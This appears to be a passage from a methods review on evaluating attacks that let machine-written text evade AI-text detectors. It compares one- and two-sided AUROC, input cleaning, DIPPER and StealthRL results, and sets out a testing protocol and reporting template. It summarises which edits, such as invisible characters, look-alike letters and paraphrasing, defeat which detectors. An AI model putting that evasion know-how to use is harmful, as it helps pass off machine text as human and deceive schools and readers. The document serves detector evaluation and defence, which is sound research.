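Most tests of an attack compare altered machine text with unaltered human text. Shill and Nandi also altered the human text. Write S for the detector's score, H for the human texts, M for the machine texts, and a subscript a for texts altered by attack a. The usual one-sided test and their two-sided test are then:

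AUROC₁(a) = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

AUROC₂(a) = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

They tested nine detectors with eleven edits on the RAID text benchmark and seven on DetectRL, a collection of abstracts, news, stories and reviews. This gave 162 combinations of detector and edit. The one-sided AUROC was higher than on unaltered text in 39 of them, and significantly higher in 31. In the two-sided test, no combination showed a significant gain, and 93 showed a significant loss.

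Invisible characters produced some of the most misleading gains. The table shows results on RAID, where the edit inserts an invisible character at every other position. In the table, RoBERTa is a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers, not OpenAI's detector.

| Detector | AUROC, no edit | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Edited human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
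| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% |

In the one-sided test, the log-likelihood detector was mostly detecting the invisible characters, which made it look almost perfect. A language model can easily predict a character that keeps repeating, which probably made both human and machine text look machine-made. RoBERTa made the opposite error and scored both as human.

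Creo and Pudasaini (2025) found the same two kinds of failure in an earlier study, *SilverSpeak*. They replaced letters with look-alikes in both human and machine text and tested seven detectors. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. With every replaceable letter changed, the average fell from 0.64 to −0.01, because the detectors labelled nearly everything human or nearly everything AI.

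The one-sided test still suits some purposes. If students who cheat insert invisible characters and honest students don't, the edit backfires against Binoculars, which flagged 80% of the altered machine texts at its fixed threshold, compared with 74% of the originals. The two-sided test shows whether a detector can still distinguish machine text from human text when the edit itself gives no clue.

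The number of innocent writers an edit would harm depends on how often they make it. Hardly anyone's essay has an invisible character at every other position, so the 98% is a stress-test result and doesn't predict the rate of false accusations. Paraphrasing is more realistic. After DIPPER, Krishna and colleagues' paraphrasing model, rewrote the human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20%. These are false positives only if human writing reworded by a machine still counts as human.

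### Does a stronger detector accuse more people?

Shill and Nandi also ran Fast-DetectGPT with the larger pair of Falcon models that its developers recommend, and concluded that a stronger detector is "a worse accuser". The Falcon version did better on unaltered text in both collections, but it flagged 99.9% of the human RAID texts with invisible characters, compared with 2% for the GPT-Neo version. On DetectRL, the figures were 99% and 1%.

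Their other results don't support this as a general rule. The log-likelihood detector caught only 21% of unaltered machine texts at 1% FPR, but it flagged 98% of the human texts with invisible characters. Fast-DetectGPT with the smallest GPT-2 was weaker than the GPT-Neo version, yet it flagged 70% of human texts with look-alike letters, while the GPT-Neo version flagged 1%. A detector's strength on unaltered text doesn't reliably predict how often it flags edited human text, so a tester has to measure the two separately.

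### What cleaning the input can undo

To test how well cleaning works, Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters from the edited texts, replaced look-alike letters using a table of 47 pairs, converted unusual character forms to plain ones and reduced repeated spaces to one. They kept the detectors' original thresholds. On RAID, cleaning brought detection back to 99–100% of its original rate for invisible characters, 90–100% for extra spaces and 86–103% for look-alike letters, depending on the detector. Without the step for spaces, one detector still caught none of the texts with extra spaces.

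Cleaning human text that contained invisible characters also lowered the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate from 98.5% to 1.0%. The Falcon version of Fast-DetectGPT would probably recover too, because removing the invisible characters restored 97% of the texts exactly.

Cleaning text too aggressively also causes errors. Shill and Nandi tried a standard list of 1,861 look-alike characters. It altered 15% of the original RAID texts, compared with 3% for the smaller table, and raised false positives for four of the nine detectors. Creo and Pudasaini also note that scientific papers contain Greek letters for legitimate reasons, so software shouldn't treat every Greek letter as a disguise.

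The look-alike attack in the StealthRL test, which used Creo and Pudasaini's method, had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 96.6%. Cleaning the texts first would probably have lowered this a lot, if the cleaning table covered the substituted letters. A result for this kind of edit means little unless the tester reports whether the detector received cleaned text.

Cleaning software can't undo synonym substitution or paraphrasing because it can't recover the original words. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) likewise reports that cleaning neutralizes most character-level edits in RAID but that wording changes remain difficult. Synonym substitution also made human texts look slightly more human, so it caused almost no false accusations. Shill and Nandi say synonym substitution preserves meaning, with a similarity of 0.92 versus 0.87 for DIPPER, but this is another embedding measure and may miss a changed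 claim.

They also tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, hoping to undo any attack. This lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on 100 human and 100 unattacked machine texts, because paraphrasing removed some of the evidence the detector relies on.

Krishna and colleagues proposed a different defence, in which an AI company stores everything its model writes and searches the collection for a close match. With 15 million stored texts, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages at 1% FPR. A paraphrase keeps much of the original's content, so the search can still match it. An attack that changes the content as much as StealthRL does might weaken this defence too. The defence can't cover open models that people run on their own computers.

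### DIPPER in 2023 and 2026

Krishna and colleagues trained DIPPER on pairs of English translations of the same novels. Its settings control how many words it changes and how much it reorders them. At the strongest settings, it reduced DetectGPT's detection of GPT-2 text from 70.3% to 4.6% at a 1% false positive rate, and detection of a watermark from 100% to 57.2%.

The other detectors in that test were weak before the attack. OpenAI's 2023 text classifier, which the company withdrew that July, caught 21.6% of the unaltered texts, and GPTZero caught 13.9%. DetectGPT caught nothing at 1% FPR on text from the newer GPT-3.5, so Krishna and colleagues reported its results at 20% FPR. RankGen rates how well a passage continues a prompt, and its detection rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% after paraphrasing. Krishna and colleagues attribute the rise to the paraphrases being poorer continuations than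 the originals, which is another sign that evasion can reduce text quality.

Shill and Nandi's retest used newer detectors alongside some old ones. The table compares detection rates for unaltered and paraphrased machine text at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | AUROC, RAID | Caught, RAID | Caught, DetectRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 → 0.935 | 74% → 68% | 73% → 78% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 → 0.913 | 69% → 59% | 65% → 72% |
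| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 → 0.907 | 58% → 53% | 57% → 58% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (smallest GPT-2) | 0.725 → 0.849 | 38% → 26% | 40% → 37% |
| Lastde | 0.840 → 0.814 | 41% → 18% | 56% → 63% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 → 0.693 | 21% → 6% | 42% → 37% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 → 0.708 | 23% → 7% | 46% → 45% |
| RADAR | 0.874 → 0.857 | 24% → 21% | 41% → 55% |
| RoBERTa | 0.724 → 0.814 | 23% → 19% | 17% → 17% |

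After the DIPPER attack, AUROC on RAID rose for five of the nine detectors, but detection at the fixed threshold fell for all nine. On DetectRL, detection rose for five detectors and fell for three. Shill and Nandi conclude that DIPPER no longer evades most detectors. That conclusion is fair for Binoculars, which lost only 8% of its detections on RAID, but the log-likelihood detector lost about 70% of the few it had. Commercial detectors had already shown some resistance in 2024, when Dugan and colleagues found that DIPPER raised Originality.ai's detection rate from 85.0% to 96.7% at 5% FPR and lowered GPTZero's by only 2.5 points.

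The retest shows that the 2023 result applied to particular detectors and shouldn't be used as evidence that paraphrasing defeats detection today. It doesn't refute that result, because it included neither DetectGPT nor a watermark detector. It also doesn't show that paraphrasing is harmless, because it covers only a single pass through a model that nobody trained against a detector.

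## A protocol for testing an evasion attack

Before running a test, a researcher should decide what claim the result has to support, because a claim about one detector needs much less evidence than a claim about detection in general. The table lists five claims, from weakest to strongest, and the minimum evidence needed for each.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The attack evades this detector | Detection rates before and after the attack, on the same texts and at the same threshold, with the false positive rate (FPR) at that threshold |
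| It evades other detectors of the same kind | The same rates for several held-out detectors that work in the same way but use different underlying models |
| It evades strong general detectors that it never queried | The same rates for strong detectors of at least two kinds that had no part in building the attack and did not train on the test collection |
| It evades strong detectors whose makers know about it | The same rates after someone has retrained strong detectors on the attack's output |
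| It evades any possible detector | No test can provide this |

A single good detector is enough to refute the last claim, but testing can't prove it, however many detectors fail, because a tester can only try detectors that exist.

### The steps in order

1. State what the attacker can see and how many queries the attack makes. Queries made while building the attack should be counted separately from queries made for each text. StealthRL, for example, queries detectors only during training, while the version of Adversarial Paraphrasing in the same test made four queries to RoBERTa for every text. If the attacker tries several versions on the target and keeps the best, the tester should report the number of tries, because more tries raise the success rate.

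2. Choose detectors by their clean detection rate on the texts in the test, and fix the minimum in advance. A minimum of 80% at 1% FPR is a reasonable convention, since it keeps the attack success rate (ASR) with no attack at or below 20%. Binoculars, at 74%, would narrowly miss it on the RAID texts that Shill and Nandi used. A good result on other texts is no substitute. On news articles at 5% FPR, Dugan and colleagues found that Binoculars caught every GPT-4 text when the model always chose its most probable next word. It caught 0.1% of texts from Mistral, an open model, when the words came from random sampling with a penalty on repetition. The panel should also include different kinds of detector, because close relatives tend to succeed and fail together.

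3. Run each detector with the underlying models its developers recommend, and record the exact version. A smaller model can turn a strong detector into a weak one with the same name. With a commercial detector, the tester should score the original and attacked texts on the same day, so that an update is unlikely to fall between the two runs.

4. Match the texts in length and format. Epoch AI removed titles and headings from every passage in its test of style imitation. GPT-5.5 wrote about 1.5 times the requested length, so Epoch AI shortened its passages, and some then ended in the middle of a thought. It therefore cut the last sentences from other passages too. Otherwise an abrupt ending could have given away which texts came from GPT-5.5.

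5. Set each threshold on human texts that have no other role in the test, then measure the FPR on a second set of human texts. The second set shows whether the threshold holds for new writing, especially if it comes from a different source. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the TPR at 1% FPR, because accuracy alone can mislead. They point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags innocent content, or useless if it flags a lot of it.

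6. Publish the clean detection rates, and include a plain paraphrase by the same base model. The clean rates show what the detector missed anyway, and the paraphrase shows how much of the remaining effect comes from rewriting alone.

7. Report every detector separately, with its conditional ASR, and put the strongest detector's result in the abstract. In the test by Dugan and colleagues, paraphrasing raised the detection rate of OpenAI's large RoBERTa detector from 56.7% to 72.9% and lowered GLTR's from 62.6% to 47.2%. Across the six detectors in their comparison of attacks, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points. That average would suggest that paraphrasing hardly mattered.

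8. Test strong detectors in three roles: held out, directly targeted and retrained. If the attack fails on a held-out detector, an attack aimed at that same detector helps to show whether the detector is robust or the original attack was just badly aimed at it. A retrained detector shows whether the attack still works once the defender has seen its output. The defender should retrain on one set of attacked texts and test on another, and the attacker should then get a chance to adapt.

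9. Check that the attacked texts keep their meaning. The tester should choose the minimum similarity before seeing any results and count only the texts that reach it. Some people should also read a sample, since automatic measures can miss a reversed claim.

10. Make the same edit to human texts and report how many of them the detector flags. Otherwise a detector that has only learned to recognize the edit will look robust.

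11. Repeat the test on a second collection, and release the code and the score of every text. The two retrained defences that Carlini and Wagner tested did well on handwritten digits against an attacker who ignored them, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, a 70% detection rate came with a 40% FPR. Carlini and Wagner also had to rebuild seven of the ten methods they studied, because the original researchers hadn't released the code.

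### How many texts are enough?

If a detector's true FPR is p, the rate measured on n independent human texts has a standard error of:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At an FPR of 1%, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points with 500 human texts and 0.08 points with the 15,310 in the StealthRL test. The estimate from 500 texts depends on only about five flagged texts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%.

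This error also affects the measured strength of the attack, because a small change in the threshold changes the share of machine texts the detector catches. Under StealthRL, MAGE caught 8.9% of texts at 1% FPR and 27.2% at 5% FPR, so each extra point of FPR added about 4.6 points of detection on average. If Ranganath and Ramesh had set the threshold on 500 human texts, the error in the threshold alone would have given MAGE's 8.9% a margin of about ±4 points.

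The published 95% interval for that figure is 8.4% to 9.3%. Sampling error in the 14,656 machine texts alone would produce an interval about this wide, so the calculation seems to treat the threshold as exact. Including the threshold's error would widen the interval to roughly 8.0% to 9.8%. The difference is harmless here, but in a small test the human texts can be the larger source of error.

The formula fails when a detector flags nothing, because it then gives an error of zero. If the true flag rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test. If the passages were independent, a true FPR of up to about 0.6% would still be plausible.

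But the passages came from only 99 authors, with five from each, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they are not fully independent. If a detector mistakes one passage by a writer for machine text, it may well make the same mistake with the other four. A common correction replaces n with a smaller effective number of texts:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of passages per author, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two passages by the same author. If ρ is 0.5, the 495 passages count as 165 independent ones, and the upper limit on the FPR rises to 1.8%. If ρ is 1, they count as 99, and the limit is 3.0%. The test gives no estimate of ρ, because neither detector flagged anything. Using one passage from each of 495 authors would have avoided the problem.

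Epoch AI considers the miss rates unaffected because each AI passage was a separate generation. That may be too optimistic, since all three models imitated the same 99 authors, and one author who is easy to imitate could account for three misses.

Testing more texts can't make up for having few detectors. The StealthRL test measured each detection rate precisely, but four detectors are a small sample of detectors in general. To estimate the uncertainty from sampling detectors, Mamede and colleagues removed each of the 60 deepfake detectors in their study in turn and recalculated. A tester with four detectors can at least report how the average changes when each one is left out.

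### What existing benchmarks supply

A tester can take some of the texts from public benchmarks. RAID, by Dugan and colleagues, covers many language models and simple attacks. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) concentrates on repeated paraphrasing. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) presents SHIELD, which varies the strength of each attack and scores detectors partly on how stable their FPR is.

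| | RAID | PADBen | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Documents in 8 genres | Single sentences and pairs | Documents in 7 genres |
| Source of machine text | 11 models, including GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 small open models |
| Attacks | 11, none using a detector | 1 or 3 rounds of paraphrasing | 3 kinds of word replacement, at graded strengths |
| Edited human texts | Apparently | Yes | No |
| Threshold | 5% FPR | 1%, 5% and 10% FPR | Refitted for each condition |
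| Commercial detectors tested | 4 | None | None |

None of the three includes an attack guided by a detector's scores, so a new attack still needs its own test. RAID is the best source of varied text and of clean detection rates. It contains 6,287,820 texts, exactly twelve times the number of original human and machine documents, which implies that the human documents also went through all eleven attacks, as step 10 requires. To limit overfitting, Dugan and colleagues keep the labels of 10% of the data secret, and their leaderboard separates detectors trained on RAID from the rest. They also warn that RAID's machine text will become outdated.

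PADBen has some human sentences paraphrased by people and others paraphrased by language models, which makes it useful for testing edits to human text. But its detectors are too weak to test an attack. RADAR, the best of the eleven, caught 6.3% of unattacked machine sentences at 1% FPR and 6.2% after three rounds of paraphrasing. Zha and colleagues conclude that paraphrased machine text remains detectable, citing RADAR's AUROC of 0.909 on pairs of sentences. The AUROC did hold up under the attack, but RADAR detected very little at a low FPR before or after it. Single sentences may be too short for these detectors.

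PADBen's most informative result comes from having language models paraphrase both the human and the machine text. On single sentences, RADAR's AUROC fell from 0.79 for the original texts to 0.63 for the paraphrases. It was 0.80 when only the machine text was paraphrased, so a test limited to that case would have missed the loss.

SHIELD addresses a real problem, because a school has to use one threshold for many kinds of writing. For each condition, such as a genre or a language model, Ayoobi and colleagues find the threshold with the widest gap between TPR and FPR and record the FPR there. They then calculate the standard deviation σ of these FPRs:

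stability = 2^(−10σ)

The score is 1 if the FPR is the same in every condition, and it halves for every 10 points of standard deviation.

However, this doesn't measure how a fixed threshold behaves. Suppose human-written news articles score around 0.2 on a detector and human-written essays around 0.6. Thresholds of 0.5 for news and 0.9 for essays might both give an FPR of 5%, and the detector would get a perfect stability score. But a school that used 0.5 for everything would flag most of the essays. It would be better to keep one threshold and report its FPR on each kind of human text.

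An attack can raise a detector's stability score while making detection worse. Replacing random words in text from Mistral 7B lowered Binoculars' AUROC from 0.906 to 0.739 but raised its stability from 0.46 to 0.53. Ayoobi and colleagues guard against this by multiplying stability by a detection measure that gives most weight to performance at low FPRs, and the combined score fell in this case.

The same attack raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.710 to 0.837. Ayoobi and colleagues suggest that RADAR's training against paraphrases may explain this. But they replaced words only in machine text, so RADAR may have been detecting the replacements. A tester can still use SHIELD's graded attacks to see how much of a text must change before detection fails.

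### The checklist applied to StealthRL

Ranganath and Ramesh follow much of this protocol. They state how many queries each attack makes, fix the FPR, publish clean rates for every detector, include a plain paraphrase by the same base model and measure quality in several ways. They also ran StealthRL twice more with different random seeds. MAGE detected 9.3% and 9.1% of the texts in those runs, compared with 8.9% in the first, so the low rate wasn't due to one lucky seed. Their code and trained model are public.

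The most important omission is a strong detector from outside the benchmark, since MAGE was trained on the same collection. Binoculars was less independent than the label "held out" suggests, because Ranganath and Ramesh used its scores to choose among training runs. MAGE was therefore the only detector not used to build the attack.

They also set each threshold on the same 15,310 human texts they used for evaluation. With so many texts, each threshold should work about as well on similar writing, but the test doesn't show how many human texts from another source it would flag. They don't report conditional ASR, though they must have the scores needed to calculate it. They also didn't aim the attack at a strong detector, retrain a detector on the attack's output or paraphrase any human texts.

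It is also unclear which version of StealthRL they selected. The run they chose in their selection test kept a similarity of 0.973 to the original texts, but in another small test of what they call the selected policy, similarity was only about 0.90, much closer to the final result. The two tests may have used different versions of the model. Running the public model on the selection texts could settle the question.

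The evidence supports the claim that StealthRL evades the detectors in this test, including one strong classifier on familiar material, though it considerably damages the text's meaning. The evidence doesn't yet support a claim about strong general detectors. Ranganath and Ramesh sometimes limit their conclusions to the detectors they tested, but elsewhere they call current AI-text detectors brittle in general.

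A small extra test on a good commercial detector would help. It could use 300 human texts, 300 original machine texts, 300 plain paraphrases and 300 StealthRL paraphrases. At Pangram 4's reported price of $0.05 per 100 words, this would cost about $120 if the texts averaged 200 words.

### Cost and closed access

A small team that can't complete all eleven steps can leave out retraining and targeting strong detectors, which take the most work, if it also leaves out the claims that depend on them. Clean rates, separate human texts and a plain paraphrase take less work, and without them even a result on one detector is hard to interpret.

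A reduced version could use 300 machine texts and 300 human texts by 300 different authors, each about 500 words. The team would score the original machine texts, their plain paraphrases, their attacked versions, and the human texts before and after the same edit. Scoring these 1,500 texts would cost about $375 at Pangram 4's price. A pilot with 50 machine texts would cost $12.50, and the team could drop any detector that caught fewer than 40 of them.

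This sample is just large enough to check an FPR of 1%. If the detector flags none of the 300 human texts, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a single flag raises the upper limit on that rate to about 1.6%. For machine texts, a measured detection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about six points either way. The test could therefore distinguish a humanizer that hides 1% of texts from one that hides half, but it could not distinguish 10% from 13%.

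Closed access is harder to solve with money. Some services report only a label, so a tester can't set the threshold. The tester can still treat the label as the result of a fixed threshold and measure its FPR, as Epoch AI did with each detector's default verdict. The detectors may then have different FPRs, which makes comparisons between them less fair but doesn't affect a before-and-after comparison on one detector. Epoch AI's Originality.ai subscription also didn't include automated access, so Epoch AI uploaded the passages through the website and rescored two by hand after they failed.

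Outsiders can't retrain a commercial detector or keep an old version, so a good compromise is to test one strong commercial detector and one strong open one. The commercial result shows how the attack does against a product people use, and others can repeat the test on the open detector or retrain it later. If no open detector reaches the minimum clean rate on the chosen texts, the team should report that rather than lower the minimum.

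### A reporting template

A paper should fill in a column like this for each detector. The example uses StealthRL on MAGE, with figures from Ranganath and Ramesh or limits calculated from those figures.

| Item | StealthRL on MAGE |
|---|---|
| Claim the test should support | Evades a detector that the attack never queried |
| Detector, version and date | Public MAGE classifier; date not reported |
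| Role in building the attack | None |
| Trained on the test collection? | Yes |
| Queries to this detector | None |
| Attempts per text | 1 |
| Human texts used to set the threshold | 15,310 |
| FPR on separate human texts | Not reported |
| Machine texts | 14,656 |
| Clean detection rate (95% interval) | 84.3% (83.7–84.9%) |
| Caught after plain paraphrase | 72.0% (71.3–72.7%) |
| Caught after attack | 8.9% (8.4–9.3%) |
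| Caught in repeat runs | 9.3%, 9.1% |
| Conditional ASR, plain paraphrase | Not reported; between 15% and 33% |
| Conditional ASR, attack | Not reported; between 89% and 100% |
| ASR counting only texts that keep their meaning | Not reported; at most 35% if entailment must be 0.9 or higher |
| FPR on human texts after the same edit | Not reported |
| Caught when the attack targets this detector | Not tested |
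| Caught after retraining on the attack | Not tested |
| Result on a second collection | Not tested |
| Code, texts and scores released | Code and model |
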